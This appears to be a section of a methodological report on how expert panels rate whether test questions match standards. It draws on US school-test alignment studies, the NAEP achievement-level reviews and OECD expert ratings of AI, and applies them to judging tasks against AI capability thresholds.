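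The word "essential" causes trouble when a model can reach a threshold in more than one way, as with OpenAI's High level for cyber capability. One expert could truthfully answer that no vulnerability task is essential, because a model could reach the level by automating whole operations instead, and another could say the same about the tasks on full operations. Both groups of tasks would then get low CVRs, and an organiser following Lawshe's rule would throw out tasks that could show a model had reached the threshold. The organiser can avoid this by having the judges rate each route separately, asking whether a task is essential to that route.

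## School tests and content standards: how judges are chosen, trained and compared

American states publish content standards, which list what pupils should know and be able to do in each subject and grade. States must also convince federal reviewers that their tests match these standards, so since the late 1990s they have asked panels of teachers and other specialists to rate the questions. Many panels use a method that Norman Webb of the University of Wisconsin first set out in *Criteria for Alignment of Expectations and Assessments in Mathematics and Science Education* (1997). Reynolds and Moncaleano (2021) call it one of the most popular methods in *Digital Module 26*, a training course for test specialists.

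Content standards normally have two layers. Broad areas, such as geometry, contain specific objectives, such as classifying triangles by their angles. States have different names for these layers, but this section uses "area" and "objective" throughout.

### Webb's procedure at work in Nebraska

The Nebraska Department of Education's *Alignment Analysis of Nebraska Content Standards and Indicators* (2010) describes step by step how seven reviewers checked the state's mathematics tests for seven grades, over three days in Lincoln in October 2010. Four of the reviewers were mathematics educators from Nebraska with long teaching experience. The other three came from elsewhere and knew about standards, curriculum or test design. Panels in other states have been about the same size. Six people rated a fifth-grade mathematics test for the Florida Department of Education, and panels in Massachusetts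 had seven to nine members.

A facilitator first trained the reviewers to use depth-of-knowledge levels, which describe how much thinking a question requires. *Webb Alignment Criteria* defines four levels. Level 1 is recall, including familiar one-step procedures. Level 2 requires some decision about how to approach the problem. Level 3 requires reasoning and planning, often with evidence or an explanation, and Level 4 requires complex reasoning, usually over an extended period.

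To apply these levels, judges have to consider what a question requires the pupil to do, as well as its length and wording. A pupil who takes a river's temperature every day for a month and then graphs the results is working at Level 2, because the work is long but repetitive. A study of the river that has to take several variables into account is at Level 4. Questions that use the word "explain" can also be at different levels, depending on what the pupil has to explain.

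The reviewers then gave each objective a level, first alone and then as a group, which had to agree on one level. Next they took the test themselves. For practice, each reviewer decided which objective each of the first three questions measured and at what level, and the group compared answers without having to agree. They rated the remaining questions alone. Throughout, they noted what Webb calls the source of challenge, where a question is hard for the wrong reason, such as misleading facts or two possible correct answers.

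The group had to agree on the levels of the objectives, but not of the questions, because every judge compares the questions with the objectives. If one judge thinks an objective calls for Level 2 and another thinks Level 3, they can disagree about whether a question is demanding enough even though they read the question in the same way. WCER's *WAT Web Alignment Tool*, the University of Wisconsin's online version of the method, enforces the same rule by accepting only one set of levels for the objectives from each group.

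Webb's judges also don't know which objective the writer of a question had in mind. Russell and Moncaleano (2020), in *Examining the Impact of a Consensus Approach to Content Alignment Studies*, point out that judges using a rival method from the organisation Achieve do know this. Hiding the intended objective seems wise, because it's easy to agree with a label that is already attached.

### The four criteria and their cut-offs

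Once the ratings are in, the organiser averages them and applies four criteria to each area of the standards. These are the cut-offs Nebraska used:

| Criterion | What it checks | Met | Weakly met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical concurrence | Whether the test has enough questions on the area | 6 or more | 5 to 5.9 |
| Depth-of-knowledge consistency | Share of questions at or above the level of their objective | 50% or more | 40% to 49% |
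| Range of knowledge | Share of the area's objectives with at least one question | 50% or more | 40% to 49% |
| Balance of representation | How evenly the questions are spread over those objectives | Index of 0.70 or more | 0.60 to 0.69 |

Webb gives a reason for each number, but the reasons would also allow other numbers. He estimated that six questions would sort about 63% of pupils the same way, as having mastered the area or not, if they took two equivalent tests. He assumed that a single question is a weak guide and that the pass mark equals the average score. Tossing coins would sort about half of the pupils the same way, so 63% isn't much, and Webb says that a state reporting results area by area should want a higher figure. His argument for the depth criterion also supports only a modest demand. If a pupil must answer four of six questions correctly, and three of the six are at full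 depth, the pupil must get at least one of those three right.

The balance index compares the actual spread of questions with a perfectly even one:

balance = 1 - ½ × Σ |1/O - q/Q|

where O is the number of objectives with at least one question, q is the number of questions on one of those objectives, Q is the total for the area, and the sum runs over the O objectives. Twelve questions divided equally among four objectives give an index of 1. A split of 6, 2, 2 and 2 gives 0.75, which passes, and a split of 9, 1, 1 and 1 gives 0.50, which fails. The index ignores objectives that have no questions, so a test that puts all twelve on a single objective also scores a perfect 1. Only the range criterion would catch that.

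An organiser could apply the four criteria to a capability threshold, but their cut-offs would be much too lenient. The range criterion lets a test skip half the objectives, which could include the only route by which a model can reach the threshold. The depth criterion lets half the tasks fall below the threshold's level, and a model could get a respectable score from those alone.

Nebraska's tests were judged on four criteria in each of four areas and seven grades, which makes 112 verdicts. The tests fully met the criterion in 109 of these and weakly met it in the other three, all of which concerned the balance criterion.

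### How much the verdict depends on the judges

The Nebraska reviewers agreed much less about individual questions than those verdicts suggest. All seven assigned the same depth-of-knowledge level to only 12% of the questions in grade 3 and 38% in grade 7, the grade with the most agreement. Yet the intraclass correlation for the same ratings was between 0.75 and 0.86, above the report's minimum acceptable value of 0.70.

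Both results can be right. If each of seven people picks the most common answer 80% of the time, all seven will do so on only 21% of questions. The correlation seems to describe the average of seven ratings, since the report says that adding reviewers may raise it. In that case, 0.75 for the panel corresponds to only about 0.30 for one reviewer, so a single reviewer's rating is not dependable even though the panel's average is fairly dependable.

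The choice of judges matters a good deal. Herman, Webb and Zuniga (2005), in *Measurement Issues in the Alignment of Standards and Assessments*, recruited 20 judges, about three times the usual number, from University of California faculty and high school mathematics teachers. The judges compared the Golden State Examination in mathematics with the university's statement of the competencies it expects. For each question they recorded a main topic, a second topic, how central the topic was to the question, and the depth of knowledge it required. Their ratings varied considerably, and different subsets of the 20 gave different results for how well the examination matched the statement. The results also depended on the type of judge and on the rule for deciding when judges agreed. Studies usually have only one panel, so their organisers cannot see what a different panel would have concluded.

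Norman Webb helped to examine how his method treats disagreement among judges. Webb, Herman and Webb (2006), in *Alignment of Mathematics State-level Standards and Assessments*, found that judges disagreed substantially about which objective a question measured. Accounting for this disagreement made the match between tests and standards look weaker and changed its pattern, including which standards seemed well covered compared with others.

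An invented example shows how averaging can hide such disagreement. Eight judges code a test, and all eight assign the same four questions to measurement. Two judges assign each of another eight questions to measurement. That makes 32 + 16 = 48 assignments, or six per judge on average, which is enough for measurement to pass. But if a question counts only when most of the judges assign it to measurement, only four questions count and measurement fails.

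The choice of rule also had a large effect in Oregon. *The Alignment of the easyCBM Grades 3-5 Math Measures* (Park, Irvin and colleagues, 2012) examined school tests developed by the University of Oregon. Five reviewers in all compared the 45 questions of the autumn grade 3 test with a set of national standards. For 32 questions, or 71%, the objective that reviewers chose most often came from grade 3. For all 45, at least one reviewer saw a match with grade 2 or 3. *Alignment of easyCBM® with Standards in Grades K-8* (Tindal, 2026) reports a figure of about 98% for the grade 3 tests over the whole year. That figure appears to use the more generous rule, so a reader who saw it alone could easily mistake it for near-unanimous approval.

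### Letting judges discuss and revise

One remedy for disagreement is to let judges discuss their ratings. Russell and Moncaleano tried this on twelve Massachusetts state tests, each with 25 to 40 questions. Four panels of teachers, two for mathematics and two for English, rated three tests each. The teachers already knew the state's standards, and the organisers chose them to reflect the state's geography and population. After training and practice, each teacher rated every question alone. If fewer than 70% of a panel agreed on a question's objective or depth, the panel discussed it, and members could then change their ratings.

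Agreement rose on every test. The ranges below cover the six tests in each subject:

| Share of questions on which at least 70% of the panel agreed | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, mathematics | 51% to 80% | 91% to 100% |
| Depth, English | 64% to 88% | 92% to 100% |
| Objective, mathematics | 56% to 76% | 79% to 100% |
| Objective, English | 36% to 60% | 76% to 100% |

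The low initial agreement on objectives in English is less worrying given that judges had 30 to 50 objectives to choose from, but only three levels of depth. In an earlier Oregon study that Tindal summarises, thirteen teachers rated how well questions matched curriculum topics, and their ratings of content were more reliable than their ratings of depth. Agreement figures from different studies are therefore comparable only if the judges chose from similar options.

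Discussion changed only 15 of the 220 overall verdicts that Webb's criteria produced across the twelve tests, nine for the better and six for the worse. Four of those changes were on the grade 8 English test, a quarter of its verdicts. On each of the other eleven tests, no more than 10% of verdicts changed. Russell and Moncaleano doubt that discussion is worth the time and expense if it only increases agreement, but they call for more research.

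This result can be reconciled with the finding by Webb and colleagues that disagreement matters, because the two studies changed different things. Russell and Moncaleano changed the ratings but kept the usual averages, while Webb and colleagues changed how disagreement counts. Webb's method uses averages and wide bands, so many ratings can change without altering the verdict. A question can move from one objective to another in the same area without affecting the number of questions on that area, and an area with 80% of its questions at full depth can lose several before it falls below 50%. A stable verdict may therefore mean only that the criteria are too coarse to reflect the judges' disagreements.

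A developer may draw a conclusion about a capability threshold from a model's failure on a single task, so a change that wouldn't affect a Massachusetts verdict could matter a lot. Panels therefore have a reason to discuss contested tasks, even if discussion rarely changes the verdict on a whole test.

### Whether discussion makes judges more accurate

These results don't show that the revised ratings were better. The Massachusetts study had no answer key to check the ratings against. It also had no group that rated the questions twice without discussing them, so some of the changes may have come from a second look rather than from the discussion. On three of the English tests, all eight judges changed the objective for at least one question. The discussion may have uncovered something that all eight had missed, or they may have followed a confident colleague, and the ratings would look the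 same either way.

Research on setting pass marks has a better check, because researchers can compare judges' predictions with test-takers' performance. Russell and Moncaleano review several such studies. In a 2008 experiment, Clauser and colleagues found that discussion brought judges' estimates closer to one another but no closer to actual performance. A 2003 analysis of 113 studies also found less variation, on average, when judges had discussed their estimates. In 2014, Deunk and colleagues examined 15 group discussions and found no pattern in whether they raised or lowered pass marks, and no relationship between a discussion's length or focus and how far the judges converged. This evidence is indirect, because predicting a pupil's success differs from placing a task at a level, but it gives little reason to assume that agreement reached through discussion is more accurate.

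Real performance data improved the estimates, but judges may copy it. In a 2009 study, judges changed their estimates so much to fit the data that they seemed to be deferring to it instead of using their own expertise. When researchers in a later study gave judges partly false data and warned them about it, the judges relied on it less. For capability thresholds, this suggests that organisers should collect alignment ratings before telling judges which tasks a model has solved, because an expert who knows that a model succeeded may decide that the task was easier than it looked.

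When judges rate independently, one who misreads a task will never find out. The arrangement in Massachusetts seems a sensible compromise. Judges rated independently, discussed only the contested questions, and could then revise their ratings. When the panels disagreed about the level of an objective, members had to make a case for each level that anyone had chosen, so a lone dissenter's view was heard. Some judges held out, and on three of the tests at least one changed no depth ratings. An organiser can further reduce the pressure to conform by collecting the second ratings privately. Keeping both sets of ratings lets anyone see how much of the final agreement came from discussion.

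### Correcting for severe and lenient judges

Organisers can also deal with some disagreement after collecting the ratings, without asking anyone to change their mind. If every judge rates every task, a strict judge has little effect on comparisons between tasks. But when organisers divide a large pool of questions among many judges, a question can get low ratings only because its judges were strict.

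Anderson, Irvin and colleagues (2015), in *Gauging Item Alignment Through Online Systems While Controlling for Rater Effects*, corrected for this in a pool of 1,345 mathematics questions. They used a Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. In its simplest form, where a judge can only call a task aligned or not, the model is

log-odds of "aligned" = b - c

where b is how readily judges in general endorse the task and c is how severe this particular judge is. Take a task with b = 1. A judge of average severity (c = 0) has a 73% chance of calling it aligned. For a severe judge with c = 1 the chance is 50%, and for a lenient one with c = -1 it is 88%. With a longer rating scale, the model adds a term for each step up the scale.

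The computer estimates every b and c together from the whole set of ratings, which works only if the judges' assignments overlap. If one group rates the first hundred questions and a different group rates the second hundred, a lower average for the second hundred could mean worse questions or stricter judges, and there is no way to calculate which. Having both groups rate some of the same questions solves this, because when two judges rate the same question differently, the difference can't come from the question.

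Tindal summarises a study of middle-school mathematics questions by the same four researchers. Fifteen teachers trained by webinar and rated about half of the available questions online, on a scale from 0 for no match to 3 for a direct match. After the correction for severity, 87% of the questions directly matched their intended objectives, or 99.6% if questions on prerequisite skills were also counted. The teachers differed only modestly in severity, so the correction served mostly as a check, and counting prerequisites made a larger difference. Counting them may be reasonable for a test meant to help struggling pupils, but a panel that did so for a capability threshold would accept tasks below the required level.

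Morton (2013), in *Judging Alignment of Curriculum-Based Measures in Mathematics and Common Core Standards*, also found that some judges were stricter than others when they rated sixth-grade questions in panels of three. For 72% of the questions, all three judges agreed that the question was aligned with the standards, and for 92%, at least two did. With only three judges per question, one strict judge can prevent a question from being unanimously rated as aligned.

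The correction measures severity against the panel's own average, so if the whole panel is too lenient, the corrected ratings will be as well. The basic model also assumes that each judge is equally strict about everything. A penetration tester who is strict about network attacks but lenient about reverse engineering would violate that assumption.

The same models can flag judges who rate erratically or agree with one another too often. According to *Table 7 Agreement Statistics*, part of the documentation for the Rasch program Winsteps, the software calculates how often judges would be expected to give identical ratings if they were working as independent experts. Agreement far above that level suggests they are behaving like "rating machines". The organiser would then want to know whether the judges had copied one another or been trained to apply a rule without thinking.

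### Choosing and training judges

The California study gives the best evidence about recruitment. Its results varied with the type of rater, so an organiser who invites only professors or only teachers partly determines the result. Nebraska's mix of local teachers and outside specialists is a reasonable response, and reporting each group's ratings separately would show any difference between them.

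Some evidence also supports checking judges on questions that have right answers. In another Oregon study that Tindal summarises, nine educators counted the syllables and sounds in more than 300 words from a reading test. Agreement was moderate across all nine but high without one reviewer who had made many mistakes. The researchers had good reason to exclude that reviewer's answers, because the number of syllables in a word is rarely a matter of opinion. It would be much harder to justify excluding a judge for disagreeing about depth of knowledge.

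That study also relied on counting rather than an overall impression of the match. The kindergarten standard required words of three sounds in a consonant-vowel-consonant pattern, so the researchers could count how many words qualified. Few did, and the researchers reported weak alignment or none. Before giving a task a level, a threshold expert could similarly record whether it supplies the attacker with a working exploit, or how many steps it leaves out. The expert would still need to use judgment, but the organiser could see where two judges disagree.

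The evidence for training judges is weaker than its universal use suggests. Webb and colleagues recommended more training and clearer objectives after finding that judges disagreed. But the Nebraska, Massachusetts and Oregon studies trained all their judges, so they can't show how much the training helped. Nor did plenty of practice reliably improve the Massachusetts panels' independent ratings. In one mathematics panel, those ratings agreed on the depth of 65% of the questions in the first test, 51% in the second and 64% in the third. The tests were for different grades, so this isn't a clean comparison, but the figures show no clear sign that agreement improved with practice.

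Training methods rest mostly on custom. Park and colleagues required a 45-minute webinar and then a trial review of three questions to gauge each judge's proficiency. Three questions are too few to screen out poor judges reliably. If the organiser requires at least two correct answers, a good judge who is right 90% of the time will pass 97% of the time, but a poor one who is right 60% of the time will still pass 65% of the time. WestEd, an American education research organisation that has run alignment studies for more than 25 states and national organisations, has its specialists write shared decision rules after a small practice set. A project leader then monitors their ratings to check that they keep following the procedure. Both practices sound useful, but a leader who corrects ratings too eagerly will bring the specialists into agreement with the leader's own views.

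Years of experience are also a customary requirement. Park and colleagues used a questionnaire to check that candidates knew the subject and the standards, and the 35 people they chose for the main review had taught mathematics for between 1 and 31 years. The study does not show that the more experienced reviewers rated questions more accurately. The 70% trigger for discussion in Massachusetts is also a convention, and Russell and Moncaleano call it arbitrary.

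Some practices take so little effort that they are worth keeping without proof that they help. Park and colleagues had some judges work through the questions in reverse, so that tiredness wouldn't always affect the same questions. They also moved reviewers from a preliminary study to a neighbouring grade, which used their experience without having them rate the same questions again. Having judges take the test first, as in Nebraska, requires more time but is probably worth it for AI evaluations. A judge who had tried to complete the airline booking tasks in the study Caban cites would have had a better chance of noticing that an agent could pass some of them by doing nothing.

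Most of the reviewers in the Oregon mathematics studies had used the tests before. They knew the material, but people who choose to use a product may be inclined to approve of it. The University of Oregon group was studying its own tests, and the company that distributes them helped fund Tindal's summary. The group published unflattering results, including the one about kindergarten words, so there is no sign that it looked only for favorable ones. A developer that recruits threshold judges from its own contractors would face the same doubt, and would need to report how many of the judges had worked for it before.

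## The US national assessment: matching questions to achievement levels

The alignment panels described so far judged what questions require, but their organisers didn't check those ratings against pupils' answers. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples of American pupils have taken since 1969, makes that check possible. Since 1990 its results have included the share of pupils at the Basic, Proficient and Advanced levels. Each level has a written description and a minimum score, so researchers can ask experts which questions belong to a level, then count how many pupils at that level got them right.

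### What pupils should do and what they can do

The National Assessment Governing Board, which Congress set up in 1988, is responsible for the levels. Its broadest texts are policy definitions, which are the same for every subject and grade. Perie (2018), in *Validating Achievement Level Descriptors*, quotes them: Basic is "partial mastery" of what proficient work requires, Proficient is "solid academic performance", and Advanced is "superior performance". Content descriptions turn these into what pupils *should* be able to do in one subject and grade. Reporting descriptions, which the board added in 2022, list what pupils at a level *can likely* do, judging by their answers. The Basic level in fourth-grade mathematics has all three:

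| Kind of description | Extract |
|---|---|
| Policy | "partial mastery of prerequisite knowledge and skills" |
| Content | "show some understanding of fractions and decimals" |
| Reporting | "add and subtract decimals to the hundredths place" |

Separate panels recommend the minimum scores, which in fourth-grade mathematics are now 214 for Basic, 249 for Proficient and 282 for Advanced. In *NAEP Achievement Levels Validity Argument Report*, a review written for the board, Davidson rejects the common reading of Proficient as "at grade level", because each state sets its own expectations for a grade and most states' levels are lower than NAEP's.

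*Reporting Achievement Level Descriptors for the National Assessment of Educational Progress* (Michaels, Egan and colleagues, 2018) describes a long disagreement among testing specialists over whether to write the description or set the minimum score first. Some write the description first and regard later changes to it as changing the standard. Others wait for the scores so that the description matches what pupils did. A description written first may be wrong about the pupils, but one written last can't serve as a standard for them because it follows whatever they achieved. Capability thresholds have to be written first, since a developer wants to know what would count as dangerous before a model can do it.

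### The 1995 mapping study

The board's first levels, from 1990, drew heavy criticism, and it set new ones for the 1992 mathematics test. The National Center for Education Statistics, the federal agency that runs NAEP, then asked a review panel whether the new descriptions were accurate. One of the resulting studies, *Mapping Test Items to the 1992 NAEP Mathematics Achievement Level Descriptions* (Sugrue, Novak and colleagues, 1995), examined whether experts read the descriptions the same way, whether the test covered them, and whether pupils at a level could do what its description listed.

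The researchers split the achievement-level descriptions into single statements, such as "estimating with whole numbers". This produced 18 statements for grade 4, 31 for grade 8 and 35 for grade 12. Each full description mentions many skills, so if judges had used the full descriptions to sort the questions into three piles, two judges might have put a question in the same pile for unrelated reasons.

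Six mathematics educators per grade, all current or former teachers, went through the whole test on a computer and, for each question, ticked every statement that described what it required. They worked alone for about seven hours on average, and half of them took the questions in reverse order. The researchers didn't tell them that the statements came from achievement levels. Across the three grades, the judges made 102,150 decisions to tick a statement or leave it blank.

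The researchers then had to decide how many ticks were enough. The table gives the number of questions that would have matched no statement at all under each rule they considered:

| Judges who had to agree | Grade 4 (178 questions) | Grade 8 (211 questions) | Grade 12 (208 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 132 | 116 | 177 |
| At least five | 81 | 30 | 120 |
| At least four | 28 | 2 | 34 |

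They settled on four out of six because the stricter rules left too few questions to study. That is understandable, but it means they chose the rule after seeing its effect. The rule is also lenient when each question has so many chances to match a statement. If every judge ticked a fifth of the statements at random, about 27% of the grade 4 questions and 41% of the grade 8 questions would still match at least one.

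Many votes were evenly split. At grade 4, at least four judges agreed that 70 questions called for "problem-solving strategies such as identifying and using appropriate information", but they split three to three on another 62. Judges had the most trouble with statements that had no specific mathematical content. One complained that the difference between a "simple" and a "routine" real-world problem was "purely a semantics problem", and many would have liked to discuss the wording with the others. The questions also caused some of the difficulty, because pupils can solve the same problem in different ways. A judge who pictures a pupil estimating the answer will tick different statements from one who pictures the full calculation.

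The test also covered the descriptions thinly. Sixteen of the 31 grade 8 statements and 24 of the 35 grade 12 statements matched fewer than nine questions, and two grade 12 statements matched none. Sugrue and colleagues point out that vague wording may be partly responsible, since judges who interpret a statement differently will disagree about which questions test it.

### Questions that matched several levels

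At grade 8, the judges matched 110 questions to both Basic and Proficient statements, and another 58 to statements from all three levels. The researchers tried three ways of giving such questions a level. They could use the highest level with a matching statement, the level with the most matching statements, or every level that matched. The choice changed the grade 8 test almost beyond recognition:

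| Rule | Basic | Proficient | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest level | 13 | 121 | 75 |
| Level with most statements | 159 | 74 | 21 |
| Every level that matched | 191 | 186 | 75 |

Some questions count more than once under the second and third rules. The researchers used the first rule for their main analysis because it gives each question a single level. They reasoned that the most advanced skill a question requires is the one that limits how well pupils do. This makes sense unless the judges are wrong about which skills a question requires, in which case a single loosely worded Advanced statement can place an easy question at the Advanced level.

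Similar wording at different levels made this more likely. At grade 4, Basic pupils solve simple real-world problems, Proficient pupils solve real-world problems, and Advanced pupils solve complex and non-routine ones. Some questions appeared in more than one grade's test, and the grade 8 judges gave 20 of them a higher level than the grade 4 judges had, even though a question should be no more advanced for an eighth-grader than for a fourth-grader.

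### What the pupils answered correctly

Sugrue and colleagues set two conditions for a match between the descriptions and the results. Suppose the questions at a level are lined up from easiest to hardest. At least 65% of pupils at that level should have answered the middle question correctly, and fewer than 50% of pupils one level below. These are the percentages for the middle question in each set, using the highest-level rule:

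| Judged level of questions | Number of questions | Pupils below Basic | Basic pupils | Proficient pupils | Advanced pupils |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 4, Basic | 6 | 43 | 47 | 67 | 85 |
| Grade 4, Proficient | 131 | 26 | 48 | 73 | 92 |
| Grade 4, Advanced | 13 | 7 | 25 | 54 | 85 |
| Grade 8, Basic | 13 | 41 | 84 | 92 | 95 |
| Grade 8, Proficient | 121 | 28 | 53 | 83 | 95 |
| Grade 8, Advanced | 75 | 37 | 65 | 84 | 94 |
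| Grade 12, Basic | 88 | 35 | 67 | 88 | 97 |
| Grade 12, Proficient | 73 | 30 | 55 | 81 | 94 |
| Grade 12, Advanced | 13 | 9 | 14 | 55 | 86 |

Only three of the nine sets strictly meet both conditions. Another four narrowly miss the second condition, which the researchers were willing to relax slightly. The other two miss by a wide margin. Fourth-graders at Basic got more than half of the Basic questions wrong, and eighth-graders at Basic did better on the Advanced questions than on the Proficient ones.

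The results for single statements were no better. Of the 39 statements that matched at least nine questions, 17 fitted the level they came from. "Using fundamental algebraic concepts in problem solving" was a Basic skill at grade 8, but only 37% of Basic pupils correctly answered the middle question matched to it. Using number sense to check whether an answer is reasonable was an Advanced skill, but 72% of Basic pupils answered its middle question correctly.

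Sugrue and colleagues concluded that the descriptions did not state what pupils at each level could do. Experienced teachers could not apply them consistently, the test had few questions on many of the skills, and where there were enough questions, pupils' results often did not match the descriptions. They advised the board to start again and develop the levels together with the test.

The study gives good reason to reject the descriptions as a guide to pupils' abilities, but it can't always show what went wrong. The result for grade 4 Basic depends on six questions, five of them about estimation. At grade 8, the judges matched the number-sense statement to 50 of the 75 Advanced questions, and any question matched to an Advanced statement was classed as Advanced. The odd result there could have come from a description that placed an ordinary skill at too high a level, from judges who matched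 questions to it too readily, or from the rule that let an Advanced match override all others. The researchers acknowledged that they assumed the judges had matched the questions correctly.

Mark Reckase, a measurement specialist cited by Sugrue and colleagues, also warned against expecting too much of a description. Any skill covers easy and hard questions, so saying that pupils have the skill means they would answer most of a random sample correctly, not that they would solve the hardest one. Sugrue and colleagues accepted this, but the statement is still inaccurate when most pupils at the level miss the question of middle difficulty.

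The 65% condition also affects the result. At grade 8, none of the six Basic statements that the researchers could check reached 65% among Basic pupils, but four reached 50%. According to Davidson, a 1995 study of the reading levels used a 50% criterion and found "compelling evidence" that the descriptions were clear and accurate. ACT, the testing company that had designed the method for setting the levels, carried out that study. The findings may differ because reading and mathematics differ, but comparing the studies' verdicts still requires knowing which criterion each used.

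### The review that Pearson ran

In 1994, Congress decided to keep the levels on a trial basis until an evaluation found them reasonable, reliable, valid and informative. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, published such an evaluation in November 2016. They first recommended checking that the test's content frameworks, questions, level descriptions and minimum scores all matched, and revising the descriptions where they didn't. Fourth- and eighth-grade mathematics needed this most, because the board hadn't revised those descriptions since 1993. The Academies also recommended more work on fourth-grade reading and twelfth-grade mathematics.

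In reply, the board changed its policy in 2018 to require reporting descriptions and regular updates to them, and published an *Achievement Levels Work Plan* in 2020. That September it hired the education company Pearson to review reading and mathematics in all three grades. The National Assessment Governing Board's *NAEP Achievement Level Descriptor Review Study* (2022) describes the procedure. Pearson recruited teachers and other educators who knew the subject, and aimed for panels that broadly represented the country. It tested the method in October 2021, revised it, and ran the main workshop with different panelists in February 2022. Both took place online because of the pandemic. Six outside experts advised on the project in about 100 hours of discussions.

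Pearson reversed the order of the 1995 study by starting with the 2019 results. A question was placed at a level if about 67% of the pupils at that level were likely to answer it correctly. The panelists studied the questions at each level and drafted reporting descriptions of what a pupil needed to know to answer them. They then compared these drafts with the policy definitions and the content descriptions, and rated each match as strong, moderate, weak or none.

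Davidson reports that most of the ratings were moderate or strong, except at the Advanced level in twelfth-grade mathematics. This is encouraging, but it was a weaker test than the one in 1995. The panelists wrote the new descriptions from questions that pupils had answered, so the descriptions were bound to fit the results. The same panelists then rated how well those descriptions matched another text. A panel that hadn't helped write the descriptions would have been a better judge.

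The board at first kept the ratings confidential. In May 2022 it told its members that they could ask for the full report but that the results needed further review before release, and it discussed the new descriptions in a closed session. Pearson's technical report, Moyer and Galindo's *Achievement Level Description Review for the National Assessment of Educational Progress* (2022), came out later that year. The committee in charge regarded the ratings as irrelevant to whether the board should adopt the new descriptions, since the descriptions reported what pupils had done. That reasoning is logical, but it meant that poor ratings would not have stopped the adoption.

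The National Assessment Governing Board's *Math and Reading Reporting ALDs for Board Action* (2022) describes two more reviews of the wording before the board's vote in August. Federal staff and contractors asked for less detail in places so that the text wouldn't reveal secret questions. State and district specialists from 13 states then sent 22 responses, about half with no concerns. Pearson cut repetition and clarified sentences but didn't change the substance, because these reviewers hadn't seen the questions or the training. Every statement had to be based on at least two questions, since a single question can be hard for unusual reasons.

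The reviewers were also supposed to make sure readers could tell the levels apart, and they didn't entirely succeed. In the fourth-grade text, Basic pupils can "locate points on a map/grid system", Proficient pupils can "locate and name" them, and Advanced pupils can do the same on a coordinate grid. Davidson's summary lists measuring objects to the nearest half unit as a skill of Proficient eighth-graders, but the board's text lists it for fourth-graders. This mistake is easy to make because the wording doesn't indicate the grade.

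The achievement levels kept their trial status after the review. The National Academies had suggested that good results could be enough to remove it, but the head of the federal statistics agency wanted more evidence. The board later extended the work to eighth-grade science, history and civics, and planned to revise the reading and mathematics descriptions after the 2026 tests.

### When judges and results disagree

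A conflict between judged levels and test results doesn't show which to change. Perie describes a review of an American high-school examination in environmental science, in which five experts compared each question with the level assigned to it from pupils' results. They accepted most of the placements. Where they objected, they all agreed on a different level, and the organisers rewrote the description to fit the results. That was reasonable for a description meant to report what pupils can do, but the same edit to one meant to set a standard would make the standard depend on the results.

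A conflict can also arise because a question is hard for the wrong reason, such as a wrong option in a multiple-choice question that looks very much like the right one. Webb's judges had to note such problems, which someone can find only by looking at the question.

Perie suggests that judges place the questions without knowing the results, and that organisers investigate if the correlation between placements and results is below about 0.80. A correlation, like other measures of consistency, doesn't detect a constant gap, so Perie's recommendation to also look for errors that mostly run in one direction is useful. Organisers should decide beforehand what judges do with a question that fits more than one level. One option is to choose the higher level if the question needs skills from both, and the lower if the descriptions don't distinguish them. Under the second rule, vague wording would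 have pushed fewer of the 1992 questions to a higher level.

### Test-takers with a different pattern of difficulty

NAEP's levels work as an ordered scale because pupils find similar questions hard. A pupil who can answer most of the difficult questions can usually answer the easy ones, so a single score is a good guide to which questions a pupil will get right. AI systems may not follow the same order. One might design a replacement clock wheel correctly and then fail to read a dial in a photograph, so a model that fails a supposedly easy task may still be able to do harder ones. Researchers therefore have to test whether experts' ratings of demand predict how AI systems perform.

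When 47% of Basic pupils answer a question correctly, the figure reflects attempts by many different children, whereas 47 successes in a developer's 100 runs of one model would describe only that model. The developer could add other models, but those with similar training may share the same gaps, and there may be too few near the threshold to form a group like the Basic pupils. A list of what models at a level can do, like the 2022 descriptions, could also be out of date by the next release, while the board could reasonably expect pupils to change slowly.

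If a model easily solves a task that judges placed at the threshold, this doesn't prove that they placed it too high. For an uplift threshold, the organiser would have to check the rating against the results of people working without the model. The model's own results instead show whether it can supply the help those people lack.

For a threshold about what a model can do alone, such as OpenAI's cyber levels, the model's results matter more directly. But if an organiser moved each task down a level as soon as a model solved it, they would never conclude that a model had reached the threshold.

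## General AI tests: rating tasks on ordered ability scales

Pupils and AI systems may find different questions hard, so levels that work for pupils may not work for models. Two research projects have rated ordinary test questions with AI in mind. In the first, the OECD asked computer scientists whether AI could answer questions from tests written for people. In the second, researchers rated how much each question demands of whoever answers it, then checked whether the ratings predicted how 15 language models performed.

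### Computer scientists rate human tests

The OECD's AI and the Future of Skills project aims to help governments plan education and employment policy. Baret, Révai and colleagues, who describe its methods, explain that the project began with human tests because AI benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) often measured narrow skills and could not always be used to compare AI with people.

A pilot in 2016 used the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which covers literacy and numeracy. A group of computer scientists met for two days and judged whether AI could solve each of 113 questions, answering "yes", "no" or "maybe". Nobody had built a system for many of the questions, so the group agreed to imagine a team with one year and $1 million to prepare one using existing techniques.

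Meetings like this are expensive and leave little time for private thought. For later rounds, the OECD considered several forms of expert elicitation, which are structured ways to collect and combine experts' estimates. One is to average the answers of experts who never meet, which suits large panels and long lists of questions. Another is to have the experts talk until they agree. This suits complicated questions and people from different fields, but a confident speaker may sway the rest. Some organisers first test the experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who score well. Baret and colleagues point out that valid weights are hard to obtain and that the experts may resent the exercise.

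The OECD adapted the Delphi method, in which experts answer a survey anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again, for as many rounds as needed. It added a three-hour online meeting after the first survey so that experts who knew of relevant new systems could tell the others. It then invited everyone to revise their ratings in a second survey. Nobody did, although experts had often said in the meeting how they would change them, and the OECD dropped the second survey from later studies.

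### What the experts thought they were rating

In the 2021 round, some experts considered only whether a system could answer the given questions, while others treated the questions as a sample of a broader ability. These readings can lead to opposite answers, because a system tuned to 113 questions could still fail on the next hundred. An alignment judge faces the same ambiguity if an organiser asks whether a hacking task "shows" that a model has reached a cyber threshold. Some of the 2021 experts also thought $1 million was unrealistic for a commercial AI project.

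The OECD therefore wrote a longer briefing for later rounds, explaining what the test measured, what made its questions difficult and how examiners scored the answers. For the science questions in PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, the experts also got ten example questions. They had to describe one AI system that could take the whole test and then rate that system on each question, which kept them from imagining a different system for every question. In a study of occupational tasks, the OECD dropped the budget limit and allowed any amount of development work, provided the techniques already existed.

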